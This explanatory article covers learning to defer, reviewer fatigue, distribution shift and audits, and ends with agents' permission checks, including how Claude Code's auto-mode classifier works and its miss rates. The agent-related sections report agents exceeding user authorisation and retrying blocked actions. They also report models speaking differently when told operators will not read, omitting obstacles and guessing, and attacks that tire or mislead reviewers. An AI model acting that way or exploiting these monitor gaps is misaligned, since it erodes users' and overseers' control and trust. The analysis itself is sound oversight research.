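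Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically, under a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

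Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. A language model judged that serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so those who kept manual approval may have had riskier tasks.

A system that learns from past approvals can make the problem worse. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. If the system treats those clicks as a sign of trust, it will ask less often about the actions that users have stopped checking.

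### Why deferring more can reduce safety

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of two systems that ask a person to approve risky actions, one five times and the other 300 times. Near the end of the 300 requests, the reviewer is tired and more likely to approve a malicious action, even though the second system appears to offer more oversight.

Anthropic's figures can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose one system shows the user every command, and a dangerous one appears after 50 prompts, when users block about 5% of such commands. A second system shows only a few suspicious commands but fails to flag one dangerous command in ten. If users block 17% of the dangerous commands they see, the second system stops 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%, of all dangerous commands. That is about three times as many as the first system stops, even though some never reach a human. Both rates are very low,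 so showing fewer prompts would not be enough to make this kind of review safe.

The same thing can happen with deferral. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of 150 similar cases, while a reviewer is right on 95% of the first 50 cases they receive and 70% of any after that.

| Cases deferred | Expected right decisions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 120 |
| 50 | 127.5 |
| 100 | 122.5 |
| 150 | 117.5 |

Deferring 50 cases is better than deferring none, but deferring all 150 is worse. A rule based on the reviewer's accuracy when fresh would defer every case, because 95% is higher than 80%.

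Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system to take this effect into account. In the earlier experiments on drift, the expert's accuracy depended on the time of day or the position in the session. Here it depends on the expert's workload, which is the number of cases the system has deferred so far in the session. As the workload grows, accuracy first rises as the expert warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum.

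Because each deferral affects later ones, the system can't choose the best option for each case separately. If it defers a morning case that would gain little from review, the reviewer may be less accurate on a more important one in the afternoon. Zhang and colleagues therefore used *reinforcement learning*, in which the system learns from the results of whole sequences of decisions. It receives the image and the reviewer's workload so far. Training penalises it for deferring more or less often than a chosen range allows, so the designer can still set the coverage.

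They compared it with four existing deferral methods on CIFAR-100 images, using simulated experts. The scores are again areas under the accuracy–coverage curve, and each system was trained on the same fatigue pattern it was tested on.

| Simulated expert | Fatigue-aware system | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above 80% | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Gradual fatigue | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Accuracy falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps | 72.4 | 67.4 |

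The advantage grew from 0.8 to 5.0 points as fatigue became more severe. With a wider range of fatigue patterns, the system beat the next-best method by 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on three other image datasets.

To make one test more realistic, Zhang and colleagues used the results of a 1997 study in which radiologists' recall (the share of true findings they caught) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. Their system again did best. But they applied this decline to a simulated expert classifying images of colon tissue, so the test shows that the system can handle a realistic decline without showing that it improves a radiologist's work. The simulated experts also tired equally from easy and hard cases and never recovered during a session. A real radiologist could take a break, so the hospital would have an alternative to handing the remaining cases to the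 machine.

### Redesigning the job or automating the check

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that developers and employers should design oversight around the person who does it. Their central claim is that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine handles, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening, so they are least prepared for the rare cases when they must step in.

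The claim covers two effects with different evidence. One is loss of attention during a session, which fits the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. The other is loss of skill over months or years, which a study of single sessions can't measure. For evidence of skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, early studies of people who use language models, and users' own accounts.

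They also describe a feedback loop that can arise when a developer trains an agent to win approval. Tired reviewers approve plans that are confident, fluent and easy to skim, so training makes such plans more common. Reviewers scrutinize these plans even less, and the approval rate rises whether or not the agent's work has improved.

Their remedies include changes to both the software and the job:

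- Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what assumption the approval rests on.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the related changes together, instead of asking about each step.
- Employers require breaks, split long tasks into shifts and have reviewers regularly do the work without AI.
- The person who approves an action isn't someone who benefits from its approval.
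- The employer plants known errors in the agent's output and gives reviewers a break or more training if they miss them.

These proposals have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. Many of the measures come from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues don't test them together on AI agents. Presenting changes together also works only if the reviewer examines them. The paper cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, so reviewers who approve a plan still need to check the actions that follow.

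One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long task. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that a tired reviewer may not read them carefully and that a wrong explanation can mislead. Clearer logs also don't shorten shifts that are too long.

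Automated checks have the advantage that software doesn't tire and can examine every command. A developer who finds a weakness can also correct it for all users at once, which isn't possible with 1,053 people. When Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples, the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes.

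The same uniformity is also a risk, because a command that gets past the check once will probably get past it again, for every user. That gives attackers good reason to search for one. They can also target human reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers with requests or reassure them with harmless-looking summaries. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

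The two approaches are compatible, and Mitchell and colleagues also propose automated checks for properties that don't require judgment. If a check handles the routine commands, an employer can make the remaining reviews slower and more demanding, but the reviewer then sees few real problems. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, someone who reviews 100 commands a day will see a dangerous one about every 100 working days. That is too rare to keep the reviewer in practice or to let the employer judge how good they are.

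Planted errors could help with both. They would let an employer measure how detection changes over a shift. If a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors in the first 30 cases but only 40% after the 60th, the employer should set the workload limit well below 60, even if the reviewer could click through 200. Planted errors do take up some of the reviewer's attention, and they have to resemble real problems closely enough that reviewers don't learn to spot them.

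## When cases change after training

A system can fail when its cases no longer resemble its training data, even if the reviewer is rested and the queue is empty. This distribution shift can make the system's estimate of the expert's chance of being right, q(x), or of the classifier's, p(x), inaccurate. The consequences depend on which estimate is wrong.

### What each kind of shift breaks

*Covariate shift* is a change in the kinds of input a system receives. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) calls it a critical but underexplored problem for selective classification. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner. On its images, the classifier is 93% confident but right only 60% of the time, while the radiologist is right 88% of the time, which the system estimates correctly. Because 88% is less than 93%, the system keeps every image, and accuracy is 28 percentage points lower than if the radiologist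 had read them. If the new images had made the classifier less confident, the radiologist would have received more of them and somebody would have noticed.

A change in how common each answer is can put the threshold in the wrong place even if the images look like those in the training data. Suppose 10% of patients had pneumonia in the training data, and an outbreak raises this to 40%. The odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at an image rise sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. If the classifier gives an image a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1:4, the odds are now 6:4, or a 60% chance. The classifier answers "no pneumonia" with 80% confidence but is right only 40% of the time. Suppose also that a radiologist is right on 85% of sick and healthy patients alike, and that the system hands over an image only when the estimated gain in accuracy is more than 10 percentage points. The system keeps this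 image because the estimated gain is only five points.

If sick and healthy lungs still look as they did before, the designer can correct this by multiplying the odds by six. The estimated gain from deferring is then 25 points, so the system consults the radiologist. But this correction requires knowing the new frequency of pneumonia, and the deferred cases alone give a poor estimate of it because the system did not pick them at random.

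When the expert changes, the classifier may be as accurate as before, but the system's comparison of the two is out of date. If a radiologist who was right on 92% of certain images leaves and the replacement is right on 78%, a system with an 85% accurate classifier will still defer those images to the replacement. The hospital can discover this from the deferred cases once it learns the right answers. The opposite change is harder to notice. If the replacement is better than the old radiologist, the system may decide cases itself that it should now defer, and so never collect the answers that would show the improvement. The drift that Mou and colleagues studied in known experts causes the same two errors more gradually.

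### Why the rejector misses the classifier's mistakes

A rejector should catch the inputs on which the classifier fails, but it usually learns from the same records and often shares most of the classifier's network. Suppose staff at one hospital use portable X-ray machines only for the sickest patients. A classifier trained there may learn to treat the look of a portable X-ray as a sign of pneumonia. The rejector learns from the same records that the classifier is nearly always right on such images. At a second hospital, where everyone gets a portable X-ray, the classifier is confidently wrong and the rejector lets it answer. Nothing in the training data would have penalised either mistake.

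*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how much worse the choice of cases becomes under shift. It compares the classifier's ranking of cases with a perfect one, which keeps all the right answers before any wrong one. If a shift cuts a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 70%, a perfect ranking could still keep 70% of cases without an error. Because this benchmark already accounts for the lower accuracy, any shortfall from it comes from keeping the wrong cases.

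That shortfall grew with the severity of corruption in CIFAR-10 images. It also appeared when a cancer-detection model was tested on tissue images from a hospital outside its training data. Recalibrating the confidence scores does little to reduce it. If an adjustment preserves the order of the scores, the model keeps exactly the same cases at any given coverage. The common method of *temperature scaling* can reorder cases slightly, but it left the shortfall almost unchanged in tests without shift. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall more because it changed the ranking.

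In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two trained rejectors with five methods that defer when a measure of the classifier's uncertainty passes a threshold. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed it. They scored each system on the photographs it did not defer, giving equal weight to accuracy on healthy and diseased eyes.

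One trained rejector had learned the shortcut of deferring mostly photographs of diseased eyes, whether or not the classifier was right about them. When Wundram and Baumgartner added visual noise, accuracy on the kept photographs fell at every rate of deferral, so this rejector was deferring cases the classifier had got right. The best uncertainty method, which samples many plausible versions of the network and measures how much their answers differ, still chose useful cases to defer.

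This is evidence against two particular rejectors on one dataset, and neither was trained on a human's answers, so the study did not test a comparison between machine and person. The uncertainty methods had problems too. They were overconfident, and a small change in the threshold sometimes made a system defer everything. On photographs from a camera not represented in the training data, no classifier was accurate enough to make testing deferral worthwhile. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) also cites a finding that confidence scores learned in training do no better than simple ones computed from an ordinary classifier's output.

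### Groups that the confidence score serves badly

A misleading pattern that holds for most people but not for a smaller group can do similar damage, even if the data don't change. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets with such patterns. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

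Deferring the least confident cases raised average accuracy among the kept cases on all five datasets, but it helped the worst-served group less or harmed it. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, deferring half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as more cases were deferred, because the model was most confident about the people in that group whom it got wrong.

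Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence, counted as negative when the model is wrong. With a threshold of 1, the model keeps a case if the margin is at least 1 or at most −1. They proved that if a group's margins follow a bell curve, or one of a wider family of symmetric curves, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold for a group that starts above 50% and falls steadily for one that starts below.

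The table gives an example with two bell curves, one for group A with an average of 1 and one for group B with an average of −0.25. Both have a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, a person who is right 90% of the time decides the deferred cases.

| | Accuracy with no deferral | Share kept at threshold 1 | Accuracy on kept cases | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 84% | 52% | 96% | 93% |
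| Group B | 40% | 33% | 32% | 71% |

The gap on kept cases grows from 44 points to 64, but the gap across all the decisions people receive shrinks to 22. Jones and colleagues measured only the kept cases. Their results show that the machine serves people in group B badly when it keeps their cases, and that a higher threshold can make this worse. They do not show that deferring to a good human makes the whole system less fair.

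Later work supports the warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that abstention can widen gaps when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that a model keeps the same share of cases from each group at every threshold only if its confidence scores have the same distribution in every group. On a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the share kept differed more between groups with one common confidence score than with another, in all three vision-language models tested. On a second dataset, neither score was consistently better, so a designer has to check the groups in their own data.

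As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained the classifier to reduce the loss of whichever group had the highest loss at that point in training. The groups then had similar accuracy before any deferral, and as the model deferred more cases, its accuracy on the remaining cases improved for the worst group. The method requires a group label for each training case, and it can't protect a group that first appears after training.

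### What a conformal guarantee covers

*Conformal prediction* offers a guarantee that does not depend on the classifier being accurate. It replaces the single answer with a set of plausible answers. The designer takes, say, 99 labelled X-rays that the classifier has not trained on and records 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to each right answer. If the 90th-smallest of these values is 0.7, the set for a new image includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. If the classifier gives an image a 95% chance of pneumonia, the set contains only "pneumonia", and the machine can decide the case. If it gives a 60% chance, the set contains both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and the machine defers to a human.

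The set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time if the 99 old images and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new image's implausibility is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for finite samples and doesn't depend on the model's inner workings, but that exchangeability fails when data drift over time.

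Even without drift, the guarantee is weaker than it may sound to a hospital, because it is an average over all images, including deferred ones. If 800 of 1,000 images get one answer and the other 200 get both and are deferred, the guarantee allows 100 sets to miss the right answer. A set with both answers always includes the right one, so all 100 errors can fall among the 800 images that aren't deferred, for an error rate of 12.5%.

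Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound applies to the kept cases directly, but it too fails under shift. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows how many labels it can take to certify an error rate. With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, a rule based on the classifier's uncertainty could certify an error rate below 5% while keeping 85% of test images, and the actual error rate on those images was 2%. With 250 labelled images, two of the five confidence scores could not certify an error rate below 5% at any threshold. The bounds were strict because they had to hold for 315 rules at once. Still, a hospital that buys a new scanner may need hundreds of new labels before it can certify an error rate on the scanner's images.

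When only the mix of inputs has changed, the designer can repair a conformal guarantee by *weighting* the labelled examples. Suppose infants make up 5% of the labelled images but 20% of new patients. Each infant's image gets a weight of 20/5 = 4, and each adult's a weight of 80/95, or about 0.84. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains that this works when the weights are correct. Weighting can't help if the labelled images include no infants.

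For gradual drift, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give recent cases more weight, which loses less of the guarantee than treating all cases equally. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves a bound for a related method that shows how a guarantee can shrink. The chance that the set contains the right answer is at least

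1 − 2α − 2 × (average distance between past and present distributions),

where α is the error level the designer sets. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If infants rise from 5% to 15% of patients and nothing else changes, it is 0.10. With α at 0.05, the guarantee is 90% without drift, 70% at an average distance of 0.10 and nothing at 0.45. The true figure may be much higher, but the operator can't usually tell, because measuring the distance requires data on the new cases and their right answers.

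*Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier hardness results that a guarantee against arbitrary changes in cases after training must either assume something about those changes or allow the system to withhold some answers. Deferring to a human is one way to withhold an answer, so it can be part of a provably safe system. But the theorems don't limit how many cases people would have to decide, or guarantee that people would decide them well.

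### Sending unfamiliar cases straight to people

A designer can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs and skip the comparison of p and q for the cases it flags. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes this with an adjustable boundary, because the model may still outperform the human on cases only slightly different from its training data.

Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system should change its deferral policy according to its uncertainty instead of relying on one strategy. Pearson's 2024 thesis of the same title gives detailed results for fraud detection, using flagged bank-account applications like those in Alves and colleagues' test of workload limits. Pearson added random errors to 20% of the test applications. Where the errors were largest, the classifier did no better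 than chance on the altered applications, and its calibration error rose from 5.6% to 36.2%.

Pearson's switching system estimates how dense the training data are around each new case, separately for fraudulent and honest applications. If the data are sparse for both, the case gets an empty conformal set and goes straight to a person. The rest go through ordinary learning to defer. A second system moves its estimated probabilities towards 50% as cases become less familiar, instead of using a switch.

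The table shows the average cost of errors per 100 applications when five simulated experts received 40% of them. A missed fraud counts as 1 and a false alarm as about 0.06. The last column is for a system that chooses which applications to defer only by how unfamiliar they are, and ignores differences between the experts.

| Errors added | Switching | Fading confidence | Learning to defer | Unfamiliarity only |
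|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 |
| All features, small | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 |
| All features, medium | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 |
| All features, large | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 |

With large errors, switching had an 18% lower loss than ordinary learning to defer. When only the numerical features changed, the two were practically equal. Fading confidence did worse than switching under large errors because it never estimated the classifier's chance of being right at below 50%. If people had limited time and could improve the result more on a familiar case, the system left the unfamiliar one to a classifier that was no better than chance.

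In a wider set of tests, learning to defer usually did better than deferral by unfamiliarity when the added errors were mild and people took many cases, and usually did worse when the errors were larger. This supports switching, since an operator rarely knows in advance how severe a shift will be. But the simulated experts were designed to cope with the altered applications better than the classifier. Real analysts might also struggle with a new type of fraud, and fraudsters change their behaviour deliberately, not at random.

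Empty sets can also serve as an alarm. If α is 0.02 and nothing has changed, at most about 2% of cases should get an empty set. If 15% do, the cases have probably shifted, and the operator can see this without knowing any of the right answers. The alarm works only when the shift moves cases into sparse regions, so it would miss an outbreak that only makes pneumonia more common, or a new kind of fraud that looks just like an honest application.

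### Learning while the experts change

A system can keep learning as cases arrive instead of detecting a shift. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, the set of available experts and their accuracy can change from one case to the next. The system either answers itself or picks an available expert, then finds out only whether that choice was right.

Its random choices become rarer over time. In the main theorem, the probability of a random choice on case t is t^(−1/3), capped at one half. This is 10% on the thousandth case and 1% on the millionth. Over T cases, the total extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), so halving the bound on the average extra loss takes eight times as many cases. If one option is almost certain to be the best on every case, the total grows at most in proportion to √T, and halving the bound on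 the average takes four times as many cases.

Both results assume that a single linear rule does as well on the training objective as choosing the best scores separately for every case. The inputs can change in any way, but the relationship between inputs and right answers has to stay the same. If the system records the time, that counts as part of the input. Neither result gives a guarantee for a system that meets a truly new disease.

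In a test on 100,000 news stories, three simulated experts each began with two topics they always got right and gradually moved to other topics. The system sent most stories to experts who were good at the story's topic at the time, and its accuracy rose. The test used a different update rule from the one in the proofs.

Two features make the method hard to use in a hospital. Its random choices include diagnoses as well as experts, so it would sometimes give a patient a random diagnosis. It also has to learn whether its own answers were right, which selective feedback prevents. A safer design would explore only by sending extra cases to people.

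### Errors that coverage does not reveal

Suppose a system receives 12,500 X-rays a month, classifies 10,000 of them itself (a coverage of 80%), and defers the other 2,500 to radiologists. It gets 500 of the images it keeps wrong, or 5%. Then a software update changes how the scanner processes images, and the system gets 3,000 wrong, or 30%. Its confidence scores are as high as before, so coverage stays at 80%. The radiologists are also right as often as before. The hospital learns the right answers only for deferred images, so every figure it tracks is unchanged while 2,500 more patients a month get a wrong result.

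A random audit would expose this. The hospital picks 100 of the 10,000 kept images at random and has radiologists read them without seeing the machine's answers. It should expect about five errors before the update and 30 after it. If it investigates whenever an audit finds 12 or more errors, it will investigate less than once in 200 audits if the error rate is still 5%, and almost certainly will if the rate is 30%. The sample has to be random because these new errors are not among the images with the lowest confidence.

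The auditors will make mistakes too. If they are right 95% of the time and their errors are independent of the machine's, they will disagree with it on about 9.5 images before the update and 32 after. The rise is still obvious, but the hospital has to base its alarm threshold on the usual number of disagreements, not the true error rate.

This audit adds only 4% to the 2,500 images that radiologists already read, but it detects small changes poorly. If the error rate rose from 5% to 8%, there would be 300 extra errors a month, but an alarm set at 12 errors would go off only about one time in ten. The hospital would need larger audits or several months of combined results to notice the increase.

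Rare, severe errors are even harder to detect. Suppose the machine misses a dangerous tumour in ten of the 10,000 images it keeps. An audit of 100 images has less than a 10% chance of including any of those ten. For a 95% chance, radiologists would have to read about 2,600 images, which would more than double their workload. The hospital can audit more heavily where a mistake would be most serious, such as images from patients who smoke, and give those images less weight when calculating the overall error rate. This works only for dangers someone has thought of. Following up patients who return with symptoms can reveal other dangers, but too late to help those patients.

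Audits can correct errors as well as count them, but this requires far larger audits. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random auditing as a baseline for keeping the final error rate below a limit α, with people checking each decision with probability 1 − α. With a 5% limit, people check 95% of decisions, so even a machine that is always wrong would leave errors in only about 5%, provided the auditors are right. The paper compares this with methods that use the machine's confidence to avoid some of the checks. A hospital can read 1% of the kept images if it only wants to know whether performance has collapsed, but it has to read nearly all of them to get a guarantee without trusting the machine.

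The results also go out of date. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes that a bank automate decisions only where randomised audits with known outcomes currently support it, and leave the rest to analysts. This reverses the usual default, since the machine loses its authority to decide when the evidence is no longer current, even if nobody has found a fault. But confirming fraud takes time. If it takes two months and the machine decides 10,000 applications a month, it will decide another 20,000 before today's audit can reveal a problem.

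## Language models and agents that must know when to ask

In the cases so far, the model has given either one answer from a short list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a single number. A language model that writes a radiology report has no such list. It can word the same finding in hundreds of ways, and a report may make 20 claims, only one of them wrong. The loss that treats deferral as an extra class doesn't fit this task, because it needs a separate output for every possible answer. A designer can instead leave the language model unchanged, score each answer for how likely it is to be wrong, and defer when the score passes a threshold.

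The problem is harder still for *agents*, which are language models that work through a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files. Each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and its errors are independent, it will finish only 37% of 100-step tasks without a mistake. Some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, are permanent.

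### Deferral in a chain of actions

An agent that asks about every step saves its user little work, so it matters which steps it asks about. Suppose a task has 90 easy steps, which the agent gets right 99.8% of the time, and ten hard ones, which it gets right 92% of the time. It completes 36% of such tasks without an error. If a person who is always right takes over the ten hard steps, the share rises to 84%. If the person takes over ten easy steps instead, it rises only to 37%.

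Steps also differ in how much harm a mistake does. Let r be the chance that an action is harmful, d the chance that a person would stop a harmful action if asked, D the damage and c the cost of the interruption. If the person never blocks a harmless action, asking is worthwhile when

r × d × D > c.

This is the earlier rule for deferral with a consultation cost. Asking first lowers the expected loss from r × D to r × (1 − d) × D, and the agent should ask only if that reduction exceeds c.

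Reversibility affects D. Suppose an agent wants to delete a file that the user has a 2% chance of still needing. If asked, the user would notice the mistake 90% of the time, and the interruption takes five minutes. If a backup exists and restoring the file takes two minutes, asking saves about two seconds on average. If this is the only copy and rewriting it would take 50 hours, asking saves an average of 54 minutes. That falls to about eight minutes if the user stops only 14% of harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. An agent that can make a backup in one minute should do so instead of asking.

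D also includes any later work that depends on the mistake. If the agent misreads a request at step 3 and nobody notices until step 60, the mistake can waste 57 steps even if it is reversible.

Many of the questions worth asking are about what the user wants, which even a more capable agent may be unable to work out. If someone tells a coding agent to clean up old branches (separate versions of the code), only that person knows whether they meant to include the branches they share with colleagues. The user has information the agent lacks, like the radiologist who has seen a blood test that the machine has not.

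### Signals that an answer may be wrong

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is true. If an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, its wording has a probability of about 36%, even if every likely alternative would have meant the same thing. Averaging over the tokens removes the penalty for length, but the probability is still split among different wordings of the same answer.

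Agents that choose from a fixed set of actions avoid the wording problem. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested scores based on an agent's action probabilities, such as the gap between the two most probable actions. In 10 of 19 test environments, using these scores to decide when to bring in an expert worked significantly better than using a trained detector of unfamiliar inputs.

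Saketos and colleagues used *agreement* among repeated answers as their signal, which avoids the wording problem by counting equivalent answers together. It fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, as the model often did on their medical exam questions. Generating 20 answers also takes about 20 times as much compute as generating one.

A separate checking model can catch mistakes the first model makes consistently, unless both learned the same misconception. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the checking model in its coding agent missed 17% of a small set of real harmful actions.

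The easiest signal to get is the model's own *stated confidence*, such as a percentage or a statement that it doesn't know. This can change depending on who the model is told will read its answer. In September 2026, Anthropic reported asking one of its models, at many points in the record of a task, whether its actions might be doing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read.

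A model may also not mention a problem at all. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests, these models left obstacles, such as a missing file, unmentioned more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced the omissions.

These measurements come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which signal is best. A designer can compare signals by measuring accuracy at each level of coverage on the same cases. Even a good signal estimates only the machine's chance of being right, p, so the designer still needs to estimate the person's, q.

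### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argued that standard tests encourage models to guess. If a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer, attempting every question can only raise a model's score. The firm's own test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong answers. When it launched, all but three of the models tested were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

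Artificial Analysis defines a model's *hallucination rate* as the share of questions on which it guesses, out of those it can't answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort. The increase may not mean that the newer model guesses more, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised the questions in October and removed those that had become too easy.

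The firm's late-October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, which the firm ran at high effort for its October index. The two companies' effort settings aren't equivalent, so they could account for some of the difference.

A low guessing rate can matter more than knowledge when a person answers the questions that the model declines. In this invented example, the person is right 90% of the time:

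| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 60% | 45% |
| Guessing rate on the rest | 59% | 11% |
| Questions answered wrongly | 24% | 6% |
| Questions passed to the person | 16% | 49% |
| Accuracy of the whole system | 75% | 89% |

Model B knows less but makes the better system, at the price of three times as much work for the person.

How a test scores accuracy and guessing determines its version of Chow's threshold. Artificial Analysis's overall index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not guessing. If a model fails on half the questions and guesses rather than abstaining on half of those, one more guess would raise its expected index score only if the guess were more than about 67% likely to be right. On a test that counted only accuracy, any guess with some chance of being right would raise the expected score.

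### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a second language model that reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic calls the reviewer a classifier, though it functions more like a rejector. From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the default for terminal sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's settings files can't switch it on.

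The agent can read and search files without passing the check. It can also edit files inside the project without it, since the user can inspect those edits later through version control. The check covers most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get a bad action approved, and instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page can't reach the check directly. But without those results, the check can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

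Anthropic also tried giving the check other inputs. It did worse on real harmful actions when it was given the explanations and results. With only the actions, it missed the fewest harmful ones but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since added some context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved changes that a command could destroy.

The check has more than 20 default rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside, disabling logs and releasing software without the usual review. It must also assess whether the user authorised the particular action. In one case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block this because the job might belong to someone else.

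The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about it at length and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Data leaks missed |
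|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose ten in 10,000 actions are unauthorised. The first stage alone would stop about nine of them and block about 850 harmless actions, while both stages together would stop about eight and block about 40. Adding the second stage lets through about one more unauthorised action but avoids about 800 false alarms. The miss rate was estimated from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

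In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but treated the user's consent as broader than it was. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test, used 128 requests that left the scope or risk of the task unclear. It found a miss rate well above 17%, partly because the check doesn't review file edits inside the project. Since the requests were ambiguous by design, the result is a better guide to where auto mode fails than to how often it fails in ordinary use.

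When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. The user gets control back only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the session ends.

This keeps false alarms minor, since each usually causes only one retry. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing only harmless work would need about 5,000 checked actions to reach 20 blocks. But it also gives an overeager agent several chances to get a harmful action past the check. If it makes three attempts, each with an independent 17% chance of success, there is a 43% chance that at least one succeeds before control returns to the user. Similar attempts would probably succeed or fail together, which would lower that figure.

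Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode for work on production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand, in line with Anthropic's advice on high-stakes changes.

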